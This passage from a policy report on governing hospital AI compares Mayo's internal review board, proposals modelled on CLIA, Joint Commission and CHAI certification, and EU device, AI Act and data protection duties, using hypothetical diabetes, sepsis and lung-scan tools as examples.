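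The board also includes members from the legal and privacy departments and the research ethics committee, and it writes up each analysis in a report that those departments can use. A privacy officer can therefore hear about a new tool early, but this does not replace the privacy assessment.

Mayo also hired people from the medical device industry, including specialists in regulation and quality assurance and engineers from fields where failures can be fatal. David Vidal, a lawyer and co-author of the paper, helps lead Mayo's work on software regulation. According to UNT Health Science Center's *David Vidal, JD*, he was previously general counsel and head of quality and regulatory affairs at IDx Technologies, which makes diagnostic AI. Few hospitals have anyone with that background, and Mayo did not think it could put such a person on every product team.

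### A diabetes score goes through the board

Loufek and colleagues describe the board's process with examples detailed enough to trace an invented tool through it, though they don't follow a real one. Suppose three Mayo doctors and a programmer build a score that tells family doctors which patients may have undiagnosed type 2 diabetes. It uses age, weight, family history and one blood test.

The team first spends a few hours writing down exactly what the software does and collecting evidence of its quality controls. A regulatory expert then compares it with the four criteria that Congress set for decision-support software that is not a device. Where the FDA's guidance is unclear, the board has its own questions to help it decide. In 2024 the diabetes score would probably have fared like this:

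| Criterion | Some of Mayo's questions | The diabetes score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software does not analyse images, signals or patterns | Does it analyse the same patient repeatedly? Does it predict a trend? | Probably passes, because it uses a single blood result |
| It uses or displays medical information | Could a doctor easily explain this information to a colleague in the hallway? | Passes |
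| It supports a clinician's decision | Is the user trained in this disease? Could the output lead to earlier treatment? Has anyone published the algorithm? | Fails, because it gives a risk score for a specific disease |
| The clinician can check the basis for its advice | Can the software explain its output? | Passes, if the doctor can see what raised the score |

Most tools do not reach a board meeting. If a tool clearly isn't a device, regulatory experts review it for about 30 minutes, issue a fast-track recommendation and send the board their conclusion to read.

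The diabetes score would need a full review, which often takes about two weeks. The experts discuss the software repeatedly with the team, and the board meets at least once, often asking for more information before it decides. The board compares the software with devices already on sale, the FDA's published examples and its own earlier decisions. The comparison is easy here because the paper's examples of devices include software that scores a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes.

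The board then tells the team three things: the software's risk class, whether it needs to go to the FDA, and which controls apply. For a device, these controls include the FDA's quality rules and international standards on software development, risk management and ease of use. For other tools, the board recommends that the team keep evidence of:

- what the software has to do, and how each requirement was met
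- every change to the software
- tests that it works as intended
- cybersecurity assessments
- how the team manages its data

The board also recommends that teams consider how their software could harm patients before they deploy it. Regulatory experts help each team decide how thorough to be, based on what the software does and how heavily clinicians will rely on it.

The published account gives much less detail about what happens next. Loufek and colleagues call the board's decisions recommendations but don't explain whether a team may ignore them, who approves the launch or who can switch the tool off afterwards. They set no minimum accuracy for a tool like the diabetes score. They tell teams to control changes but don't specify which changes would bring a tool back to the board.

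Mayo used the FDA's 2022 guidance, but the diabetes score could well qualify for enforcement discretion now, under the January 2026 revision. The board would therefore have to recheck its earlier decisions on risk scores before using them as precedents.

### What Mayo has reported

The board's workload is uncertain because the published figures have question marks beside them: "(300?)" requests for assessment, "(150?)" reviews and "(15%?)" in full. They look like placeholders that nobody removed. If they are roughly right, the board had done about 23 full reviews by 2024. Loufek and colleagues also write that "hundreds" of teams have benefited and that Mayo has applied the evaluation process to "thousands" of digital tools. They don't explain the larger figure, which may include tools that never went to the board.

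They also don't report how many tools the board advised against, or whether reviewed tools harmed fewer patients than unreviewed ones. So their evidence shows that a large hospital can run such a board, but not that the board makes care safer.

The authors report that Mayo had to add experts to keep the board from becoming a bottleneck. Nurses and several medical specialties were not represented, which the authors want to change. Patients had no direct part in reviews, which the authors attribute to the proprietary nature of the products and to business risks. These are understandable reasons for a company to keep a product confidential, but they are awkward for a hospital that plans to use the product on those same patients.

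Mayo does not appear to have published an evaluation of the board in the two years since. In a separate article, *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, Mayo's ethics researchers Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues (2024) wrote that academic medical centres still lacked a consensus on how to manage AI's risks.

Later research on other hospitals suggests that oversight is often weak after launch. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, found that monitoring and maintenance were underdeveloped. One clinical informatician wanted the equivalent of a car service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, an October 2026 review, describes 12 missed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot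 in the lungs, for which it remained unclear who was responsible.

### Two general models for hospitals

Other researchers have tried to write governance models that any hospital could use. Reddy and colleagues proposed an early one in 2020, with fairness, transparency, trustworthiness and accountability as its four headings. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, a later survey, presents it as a response to a shortage of practical recommendations.

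The Reddy model places specialist panels under an executive committee, which could help a hospital decide what kind of committee it needs. The model is less helpful on what the panels should do. A 2026 review that divided AI governance into seven areas found that the model covered only two.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews frameworks published between 2019 and 2024. It included 29 articles, although its abstract gives the number as 35. Only seven covered at least six of the review's seven areas, which run from organisational structure to monitoring after launch. Most assumed the staff and money of a large academic hospital.

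Hussein and colleagues therefore built a maturity model, a scale on which an organisation rates itself and chooses its next target. It has five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", with benchmarks in each of the seven areas. A small hospital could aim for the second or third level in monitoring without first copying everything a famous hospital does.

They also combined the recommendations that at least two articles shared. For the diabetes score, these would mean:

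1. checking that the training data resemble the hospital's patients
2. testing the score on the hospital's past records
3. running it silently on current patients
4. teaching doctors what it can and cannot do
5. giving staff a way to report errors
6. watching for changes in the data or the score's accuracy

This is much closer to a procedure than Reddy's four headings, but the combined recommendations leave out the difficult details. For example, they call for measures to abort an update if there are major errors, without defining a major error or specifying who decides.

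Of the reviewed frameworks, the one from Duke University's health system comes closer to doing so. It requires each algorithm to pass several checkpoints during development and use, where it can be stopped. Duke had put 52 models through the process when it published the framework. A hospital building its own software could sensibly use Mayo's questions to determine whether a tool is a device, and Duke's checkpoints to decide whether it may proceed.

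### Gottlieb's separate track for academic hospitals

A hospital can adopt or abandon any of these models as it likes. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to make rules for hospital-built AI. In a 2026 JAMA Health Forum article, summarised in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that AI models developed and used in academic medical centres (hospitals tied to medical schools) need their own framework and should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. The three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

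Currently, if Mayo's board decides that the diabetes score is a device, the doctors face rules written mainly for companies that sell products to many hospitals. Otherwise, they have no obligations under federal device law. A separate framework would create a third option, with legal duties suited to a tool that one institution builds, uses and can watch closely.

Evidence collected during use could reasonably count for more when Mayo builds the software itself than when a company sells it, as long as somebody has a duty to collect that evidence. A company that sells software to 500 hospitals can't easily see how each one uses it, so a regulator has reason to demand strong evidence before sale. Mayo can look up what happened to every patient its software scored, and it can correct a fault without waiting for a supplier.

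Congress would still have to settle difficult questions about the scope of Gottlieb's framework, such as whether it would still cover the score if Mayo shared it with a community hospital or licensed it to a company. On a literal reading, the framework would not cover a similar tool built by a hospital without a medical school, even though that hospital probably needs the help more than Mayo does.

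In UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, some leaders of AI in health care take the opposite approach and ask for one system of oversight for health AI tools, whoever develops them. They describe a sepsis model that performed poorly because it relied on doctors having already prescribed intravenous antibiotics, by which time the doctors suspected an infection. Programmers at a hospital or a company could make this mistake.

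Gottlieb has argued for lighter FDA oversight before. In the American Enterprise Institute's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he warned that classifying advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic patient records. Healthcare Dive reported that he wanted the FDA to exempt more decision-support software from review, and that he was then a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of the health AI company Tempus. But his 2026 proposal would also add duties for hospital-built tools that currently have none.

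### Treating AI like a laboratory test

The other proposal is modeled on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a system hospitals already know. CLIA governs US laboratories that test samples from patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, enforces it. CLIA is a useful model because it regulates the laboratory that runs a test, whereas device law regulates the company that makes the test.

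In December 2024, two groups suggested adapting CLIA for AI. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) compares the quality requirements for laboratory testing and clinical AI, and concludes that most of CLIA's principles would carry over. It argues that this approach would supplement central regulation by making hospitals and professionals accountable for a tool's quality over time. In *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (2024), Herman, Reece and Gary Weissman propose a framework for decision-support AI that involves both the federal government and hospitals.

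The reason, Herman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, is that AI's results can vary over time and between places, and the FDA does not oversee what happens at the bedside. CLIA deals with a similar problem by requiring local expertise, performance checks and outside review.

CLIA has particularly relevant rules for tests that a laboratory develops itself. The table shows one way to apply them to Mayo's diabetes score:

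| Question | A laboratory's own test | The diabetes score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the step? | Establish how well the test performs before reporting patients' results | Establish how well the score performs before doctors see it |
| Who carries it out? | The laboratory, under a qualified director | The hospital, under a qualified AI director |
| What evidence does it need? | Records of accuracy, precision and other measures | Records of accuracy overall and for different groups of patients |
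| Who can stop it? | The director, or CMS by suspending or revoking the laboratory's certificate | The director, or CMS by the same means |
| What triggers a repeat? | Regular quality checks, outside test samples and an inspection every two years | The same, plus any update to the model or the patient record system |

CMS sometimes stops a laboratory from operating. In 2016 it revoked the certificate of a California laboratory run by Theranos, a company whose blood tests were unreliable. But Theranos had been testing patients for more than two years by then, so regular inspections do not catch every problem quickly.

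CLIA's proficiency testing would be hard to copy. An outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. An organiser could send hospitals the same set of patient records, but a model built for Mayo's patients might do badly on them even if it works well at Mayo. Software that writes free text would be even harder to grade.

CLIA also focuses on whether a laboratory measures something correctly, and does not require proof that the result helps patients. The diabetes score could identify the right people and still be useless if the clinic had no appointments for them. A CLIA-style certificate would not settle the privacy or research questions either.

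Herman and Reece warn that the balance in laboratory regulation is fragile, and a court ruling soon supported their warning. In 2024 the FDA had decided to regulate laboratories' own tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025. Hospital-built software could cause a similar dispute between the FDA and CMS unless Congress makes clear which agency is in charge.

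On 15 July 2026, CMS and two other health bodies asked for comments on the CLIA rules by 14 September, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases RFI on clinical laboratory regulations*. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* explains that the topics include AI that helps interpret test results, as well as "data only" facilities, which interpret results without handling a physical sample. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), an expert's blog, stresses that these are questions and not proposed changes. They also concern laboratories, so even a new rule on AI there would not cover the diabetes score in a family doctor's clinic.

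### Can a hospital judge its own software?

Mayo's board is independent of the teams whose work it reviews, but everyone involved works for Mayo, which may have spent years on a tool and may hope to publish or sell it. The board's stated purpose is to support innovation, and its experts also help teams word their instructions, marketing and articles so that a non-device tool stays within the rules for non-devices. This is ordinary legal advice, but the same experts also advise on whether the tool is a device.

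Mayo has a conflict of interest when it reviews its own software, but such conflicts aren't unique to AI. Research ethics committees usually belong to the institutions whose studies they approve, and laboratories check their own tests. The board's many physician members provide some protection, because they would have to use a bad tool on their own patients. Mayo also has a financial reason to be careful, because an injured patient could sue it.

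That reason may become stronger. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes a draft federal bill from March 2026 that could make organisations liable as developers if they substantially modify an AI system. The law firm says this raises questions for hospitals that build or heavily customise their own tools. But the threat of a lawsuit could make a hospital less willing to write down its doubts about a tool.

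Outside review is a better remedy, and CLIA provides it. Laboratories may choose a private inspector approved by CMS, such as the College of American Pathologists. *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI* describes this role. Gottlieb's proposal would need something similar, or it would give legal backing to hospitals that review themselves with no outside check.

Outside reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned a network of laboratories to test AI products but later dropped it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that critics saw the group as a way for established organisations, including Mayo, to control who could enter the market. The plan also raised concerns about intellectual property, especially if academic medical centres hosted the laboratories. An inspector who checks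 a hospital's records and methods, as under CLIA, would have less need to take a rival's model away and test it.

### Hospitals without Mayo's staff

Loufek and colleagues accept that many hospitals could not hire or afford the experts their board depends on. Hussein and colleagues found the same problem across most of the frameworks they reviewed. This is a serious objection, but smaller hospitals also build fewer tools. If Mayo's figures are roughly right, a hospital with a tenth as many proposals would have needed two or three full reviews in the same period. That wouldn't justify a permanent team, but the hospital could share one with others nearby.

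CLIA lets one person direct up to five laboratories, and a similar rule would let a group of small hospitals share one qualified AI director. CLIA also exempts laboratories that perform only simple, low-risk tests from most of its requirements. Under similarly light rules, a small hospital could build a tool that sorts appointment letters and leave sepsis warnings to organisations that can test them properly.

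Some hospitals would then have to buy certain tools or go without them, and their doctors might lose software that suits local patients better than a commercial product would. That is a real drawback, but a hospital that cannot find anyone able to check a sepsis model is also unlikely to notice when the model starts missing cases.

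## Certification and accreditation of hospitals that use AI

A hospital that cannot hire AI experts can ask an outside body to check how it manages the tools it uses. Since June 2026, US hospitals have been able to apply to the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, for a certificate in the responsible use of AI. The certification covers the hospital itself, including its privacy rules, staff training and monitoring.

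### From partnership to certificate

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that inspects hospitals against its own standards. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that planned and then dropped a network of AI testing laboratories (Joint Commission, 2025). The two promised playbooks, tools and a certification programme, and aimed to reach more than 80% of US health-care organisations.

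Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, followed on 17 September, and CHAI (2025) described it as a first instalment. It is eight pages long, covers AI ranging from diagnostic software to billing tools, and draws on a survey of accredited hospitals and on existing frameworks. It is meant to guide how hospitals use AI, and leaves others to judge whether a particular tool works.

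CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May 2026, after workshops and working groups that included more than 150 specialists. In its announcement, CHAI calls them a "step-by-step roadmap" but expects each hospital to interpret them for its own circumstances. The playbooks were also meant to help hospitals earn the certificate, which the Joint Commission launched a few days later.

The Joint Commission's AI certification is voluntary. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any health-care organisation may apply, even one the Joint Commission does not accredit, and the certificate does not validate individual products. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a narrower focus on hospitals, health systems and critical access hospitals,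 which are small and mostly rural.

On 29 July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification. The certification had launched less than two months earlier, so the network must already have done much of the necessary work. Its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026).

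### What a hospital has to show

The certification standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and a combined area for transparency, education and training. The 2025 guidance, on which the scheme builds, gives a better idea of the work involved:

| Subject | What the guidance asks for | What it leaves to the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
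| Governance | Written policies, a leader with technical expertise, a group that oversees AI tools, and regular reports to the hospital's board | Who can switch a tool off |
| Privacy | Compliance with HIPAA, and notice to patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care | When notice or consent is appropriate |
| Data security | Encryption, access controls, regular security assessments, vulnerability scans and an incident response plan | How thorough the assessments are |
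| Local validation | Evidence from the supplier, and a check on whether anyone has tested the tool on local data | How many patients to include and how accurate the tool must be |
| Monitoring | Regular checks, with more frequent ones for tools that influence clinical decisions | The exact interval, and which result should cause alarm |
| Incident reporting | Internal records of AI incidents, and confidential reports to an independent body | Which incidents to report outside the hospital |

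Some of the most specific advice concerns data contracts, which should state what the supplier may do with exported data, limit the data to the minimum necessary, forbid re-identification and give the hospital a right to audit. The first two terms address two of the main faults in the Royal Free's original agreement with DeepMind.

The security advice would suit almost any hospital software. It omits the AI red teaming that the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide recommends for high-risk systems.

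Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to check AI tools for bias "when possible". They want each hospital to find out whether a tool's training data were representative and whether anyone has tested the tool on the populations the hospital serves. A supplier can answer some of this on a model card, a standard form that describes an AI product's purpose, data and known limits. The hospital, or the supplier working with it, should also check for bias in local data.

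Incident reporting is voluntary and "blinded", meaning that the independent body passes on the lesson without identifying the hospital. Reportable events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update. If the tool is a medical device, the hospital should also use the FDA's reporting routes. Confidentiality may make hospitals more candid, and the two organisations argue that it avoids a new regulatory burden. However, because hospitals may choose not to report, nobody can calculate how often a product fails from these reports.

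Outside reporting was one of the guidance's seven elements, but it does not appear among the five certification areas or in Hackensack Meridian's list of what the assessors evaluated. It may fall under monitoring. A hospital that applies should ask whether it does, because other hospitals that use the same product cannot learn of problems from a private incident log.

### Ethics review is not a separate requirement

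The guidance's seven elements do not include ethics review, and neither the playbooks nor the five certification areas add it. At most, the guidance suggests that the group overseeing AI include someone with expertise in "regulatory/ethical compliance" and that the group write ethical standards for using the technology.

Federal rules already require ethics review for much research on people, so a certificate in everyday AI use can reasonably leave those rules out. But someone still has to decide whether a particular project is research, and hospitals that follow CHAI's own process will face that decision. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for New York clinics, recommends a silent evaluation followed by a small pilot to assess real-world impact. It also recommends that hospitals check their compliance with health-care regulations at the silent stage. A careful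 hospital would ask about research review then, but a hospital could probably earn the certificate without deciding who judges whether a project is research.

### What the assessors look at

Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives some examples of what the Joint Commission may evaluate:

- whether the hospital has written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI
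- whether it has a sound plan for finding and reducing bias
- how well it trains its staff
- whether it supports transparency, consent and education for patients

Most of these are evidence of a process, so an assessor could read a good plan for finding bias without learning whether the hospital's sepsis software misses more cases among older patients. In its announcement, Hackensack Meridian says that the assessors evaluated its monitoring processes, but does not say how many tools they examined, what they found or when the certificate expires.

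The Joint Commission's review guide for an older certificate, on the responsible use of health data, shows how it can assess a large network. If several hospitals in a centrally run network carry out the relevant work, the Joint Commission examines a sample of them and awards the certificate to the parent organisation. If head office does all the work, the Joint Commission does not sample hospitals.

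Sampling sites is a normal way to audit a large organisation, and it works well for a policy that every site shares. It is less reassuring for AI, because the same model can perform differently in two hospitals that record blood tests at different times. If the AI certificate also relies on sampling, a patient at one hospital in a certified network could not assume that an assessor had looked at the tools used there.

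### A rural hospital uses the playbooks

Suppose a 25-bed rural hospital wants the certificate, and its main clinical AI is a sepsis warning that came with its patient-record system. CHAI suggests that the hospital first list the AI it already uses, name someone to lead AI governance and create a standard process for assessing new tools. CHAI then suggests writing a checklist for approving tools, setting criteria for retiring them and reviewing suppliers every year.

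The hospital also has to judge how risky the sepsis warning is. CHAI's risk tool rates a product as low, medium or high on a series of factors. Three of them might come out like this:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the patient | High | Clinicians use the warning when they decide on treatment |
| Human review | Low | A clinician always reviews a warning before acting |
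| Openness about data | High | The supplier shares nothing about the training data |

The rating for human review is too reassuring. Clinicians can review every warning, but they get no warning about a patient the software misses. The hospital would have to look for missed cases separately, for example by checking the records of every patient later diagnosed with sepsis.

The playbooks come closer to a step-by-step procedure than the guidance does. CHAI provides a table of roles, tells hospitals to decide who can escalate a problem or override a tool, and recommends alerts for poor performance. But the hospital still has to name the person, set the alert threshold and choose the criteria for retiring a tool, and a good assessor would ask to see all three in writing.

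Some hospitals will buy software to help with this. CHAI intends the playbooks to guide its "Governance Platform Partners", which will match their products to the recommended controls. This could save a small hospital time, but it also means that CHAI is writing the controls and directing hospitals to its partners' products.

### URAC and the American College of Radiology

Two other US accreditors have started AI programmes. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits many kinds of health-care organisation, awarded its first AI accreditations in August 2026 to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). None of the three is a hospital. The American College of Radiology, a professional body for radiologists, announced its programme on 2 December. It will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s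 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

| Scheme | Who goes through it | What the assessors examine | Progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission | Hospitals and other health-care organisations | Governance, data, bias, monitoring and training | First certificate announced in July |
| URAC | Health-care companies, judging by its first awards | How the organisation governs its AI | First three accreditations announced in August |
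| American College of Radiology | Radiology facilities | Governance, deployment and monitoring of AI | Ten pilot sites planned for 2027 |

URAC's scheme could help a hospital that buys from an accredited company, because the company should be able to explain how it governs its AI. The hospital would still need test results for the particular product. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes going through the accreditation process and presents it as a way to ensure trustworthy governance. An organisation that has just earned accreditation has an interest in that view, though it also knows better than most how much work the process took.

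The radiology programme has the best chance of setting a common standard of evidence, because it covers only one specialty. Facilities that use AI to find bleeding on brain scans could all use the same measures to compare its results with radiologists' final reports. The Joint Commission would find it much harder to set one accuracy test for brain scans, sepsis warnings and appointment reminders. The pilot will be a good opportunity to test whether assessors can judge actual performance as well as policies.

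How often assessors return also matters, because an AI supplier can change its model several times before they do. Before choosing a scheme, a hospital should ask how long certification or accreditation lasts, what evidence it must submit between visits, and whether a major update to a clinical tool would prompt another review.

### Committees are more common than inventories

The available survey figures show more about whether hospitals have AI committees than about whether they test their AI tools. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online guide, cites a 2025 survey by the company Censinet and CHIME, an association of health IT executives. The survey found that 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics.

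CHAI's slides give a lower figure, reporting that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal framework for governing AI, while 72% are using or piloting it. The slides cite no source for either number, so the CHIME survey deserves more weight. Both sources could still be roughly right, because a committee can meet every month without having agreed on how to approve a tool.

Neither set of figures shows how many hospitals check accuracy or bias on their own patients, or how small hospitals compare with large ones. Asking hospitals whether they "validate AI" would reveal little, since a hospital could say yes after testing one tool out of 30. A useful survey would pick a specific tool at each hospital and ask when it was last tested, on how many patients, and with what results for different patient groups. It would also report the answers by number of beds.

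The missing inventories are also a problem for certification. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* points out that Epic, a large supplier of patient-record systems, has added AI at thousands of hospitals, most of which never had to decide to buy it. A hospital cannot test software that it does not know it is running, and an assessor who chooses tools from the hospital's own list will miss that software too.

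### Can small hospitals do the work?

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), by legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University, appeared online in JAMA in December 2025. It welcomes the guidance as progress towards a structure for AI use, according to a summary by OR Manager (2025). But it warns that the US has no unified system for evaluating AI products, so each hospital may have to take on scattered responsibilities. This could waste effort, widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals, and expose hospitals to liability.

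The tasks in the article's table include obtaining bias data from suppliers, testing on local data, carrying out regular bias audits and training each group of staff. A large network can assign these to different departments, but a rural hospital with two IT staff may be unable to follow much of the guidance.

The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The guidance partly supports this claim. A hospital does not need a separate AI committee and can use its existing quality and patient safety staff. It can also check administrative tools less often and get help with monitoring from suppliers.

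CHAI also consulted community health centres about the playbooks. Chandra Beasley, of an association that supports such centres in South Carolina, praised the playbooks for recognising limited capacity and being scalable to local needs. In its slides, CHAI acknowledges that these clinics face stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and little bargaining power with suppliers, among other problems. Templates help with the first two but do much less for a clinic whose supplier refuses to share its test results.

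I find the Joint Commission's answer convincing for policies and training, but not for local testing, because small hospitals have too few patients and better organisation cannot change that. Suppose the 25-bed hospital treats 60 patients with sepsis in a year, and the software flags 48 of them. That is 80% of cases, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the software is mediocre or very good.

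Checking for bias is even harder. If 12 of the 60 patients belong to one ethnic group and the software catches nine of them, the interval for that group runs from about 47% to 91%. The hospital could follow all of the guidance and still not know whether the software works worse for these patients.

Twenty similar hospitals could pool their results. With 1,200 cases and the same success rate, the overall interval would narrow to about 78% to 82%. For the smaller group, now 240 patients, the interval would be about 69% to 80%. Each hospital would still need to check for local faults, but this takes far fewer patients than measuring accuracy.

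The supplier could organise the pooling, since the hospitals are already its customers, but it would be judging its own product. A hospital association or university would be more independent. Either would need to include enough rural hospitals. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) warns of "rural invisibility", the risk that rural communities are so under-represented in AI's data and governance that harm to them becomes harder to detect.

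Small hospitals that apply would provide better evidence in this dispute than Hackensack Meridian's success, because nobody doubted that a large network could meet the standards. The Joint Commission could publish how many small hospitals apply, how many pass, and how many staff hours and dollars they spend. It would also need to show that their local tests were large enough to detect a serious problem. The critics will have been right if small hospitals pass mainly by submitting policies copied from a template.

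### Does certification prevent breaches or harm?

Joint Commission and CHAI list better patient safety, better outcomes and stronger data protection among the benefits of following their guidance, but cite no outcome data. Only about four months passed between the award of the first certificate and early December 2026, which is too short a time to tell whether certification is linked to fewer breaches or less harm.

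Even a year-long comparison of certified and uncertified hospitals would have to be large. If 5% of hospitals suffered a serious data breach each year and certification cut that to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 certified hospitals and 900 similar uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many breaches would have nothing to do with AI, which would make any effect harder to detect.

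Harm from AI is even harder to count. A certified hospital may report more incidents because it has trained its staff to notice them. The first hospitals to apply are also likely to be the best prepared, so they might have fewer problems than others even if certification had no effect. Researchers could reduce this bias by assessing applicants in random order and comparing those already certified with those still waiting.

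A quicker test would check whether certified hospitals are better at catching failures. With a hospital's agreement, researchers could run a faulty version of its sepsis model on past records, so that no patient was at risk, and feed the output into the monitoring system. They could time how long staff took to notice the fault and find out whether anyone knew who had the authority to switch off the real model.

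## The European Union: device law, the AI Act and data protection law together

Certification in the United States is voluntary, but a hospital in the European Union that buys clinical AI must deal with three binding laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers the product and the GDPR covers patients' data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for risks that come from the AI itself, such as biased training data.

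The AI Act's main duties for medical devices do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU is also considering a separate proposal that would remove most of these duties.

Take software that marks possible tumours on CT scans of the lungs, which a hospital wants its radiologists to use. The main duties arise in roughly this order:

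| Duty | Law | Who is responsible | Document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the purpose, determine the risk class and gather clinical evidence | Medical Device Regulation | Maker | Technical documentation |
| Pass an outside assessment | Medical Device Regulation | Maker, with a notified body | Certificate, then the maker's declaration of conformity |
| Make the software secure | Medical Device Regulation | Maker | Security evidence in the technical documentation, and network requirements in the instructions |
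| Control training data, allow human oversight and resist attacks on the model | AI Act, from August 2028 | Maker | AI evidence in the technical documentation, and instructions for the hospital |
| Find a legal basis for using patients' data | GDPR | Hospital | Record of processing, and a contract with the maker |
| Assess the privacy risks | GDPR | Hospital | Data protection impact assessment |
| Oversee and monitor the software | AI Act, from August 2028 | Hospital | Stored logs, but no prescribed plan |
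| Obtain ethics review | None of the three, for ordinary use | Nobody | None |

### What the maker does before the sale

The lung software is at least Class IIa, and more likely Class IIb, because a missed cancer could seriously harm a patient. Either way, a notified body checks the maker's quality management and technical documentation before sale. The certificate it issues lasts at most five years.

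Device law also requires the maker to manage information security throughout development and to tell buyers what hardware, network and protection against unauthorised access the software needs. The hospital's IT staff can check their network against these requirements, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to test the software's connection to it.

Software that needs a notified body is normally also high-risk under the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the official advice, points out that this does not change its device class. From August 2028, the maker will have three further jobs that matter to the hospital:

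- **Data governance.** The training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the patients the software is for, and the maker must look for bias.
- **Human oversight.** The radiologist must be able to understand the software's limits, overrule a result and stop the software.
- **Cybersecurity.** The maker must guard against corrupted training data, scans altered to mislead the model and attempts to extract confidential data.

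An ordinary penetration test can miss all three of those attacks, so it is useful that the Act names them. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for tumour detection and no threshold for how well a system must withstand an attack.

European technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail, and the law presumes that a maker who follows them complies. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

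The omnibus highlights a cybersecurity shortcut for products that already meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That act excludes medical devices, so the maker of the lung software can't use the shortcut.

### What the hospital does before and during use

Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a general legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and a separate ground for using health data, usually the provision of care by staff bound by professional secrecy. The hospital can therefore normally run the software on a patient's scan without asking for explicit consent under the GDPR, though it has to tell patients how it uses their data.

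That ground does not automatically let the maker keep the scans to train its next model. A maker that uses scans for its own purposes needs its own legal basis, and the contract should specify whether it may. The Royal Free's first agreement with DeepMind shows the problems a contract can cause when it is vague about this.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the same kind of impact assessment as British law does before any large-scale use of health data. The hospital asks its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seeks patients' views. It would have to review the assessment if the risk changed, for instance because the maker began to process scans on another company's servers.

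The AI Act will give the hospital duties that device law mostly does not. GMP Publishing's *Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices* notes that official advice distinguishes the "user" in device law from the "deployer" in the AI Act. For the lung software, the user is the radiologist and the deployer is normally the hospital.

From August 2028, the hospital will have to:

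- follow the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are suitable, such as the type of scan
- monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months
- use the maker's information when it carries out its privacy assessment
- suspend the software, and tell the maker and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use puts patients at risk

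The duty to suspend is EU law's clearest rule on who can stop a tool. But it applies to the hospital as an institution, so a radiologist who notices outside working hours that the tool has missed tumours still needs to know whom to call.

Hospitals already have one duty under the AI Act, which is to improve their staff's understanding of AI. The omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Hospitals must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

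The omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. A hospital may now use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a high-risk system if no other data would do. It must protect the data, delete them afterwards and keep them from other parties. The law permits such tests but does not require them. Because the data cannot be shared, small hospitals with too few patients could not use this permission to pool individual records. They might still be able to pool anonymous totals, such as how many tumours the software found in each group.

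### Duplicate documents and missing ones

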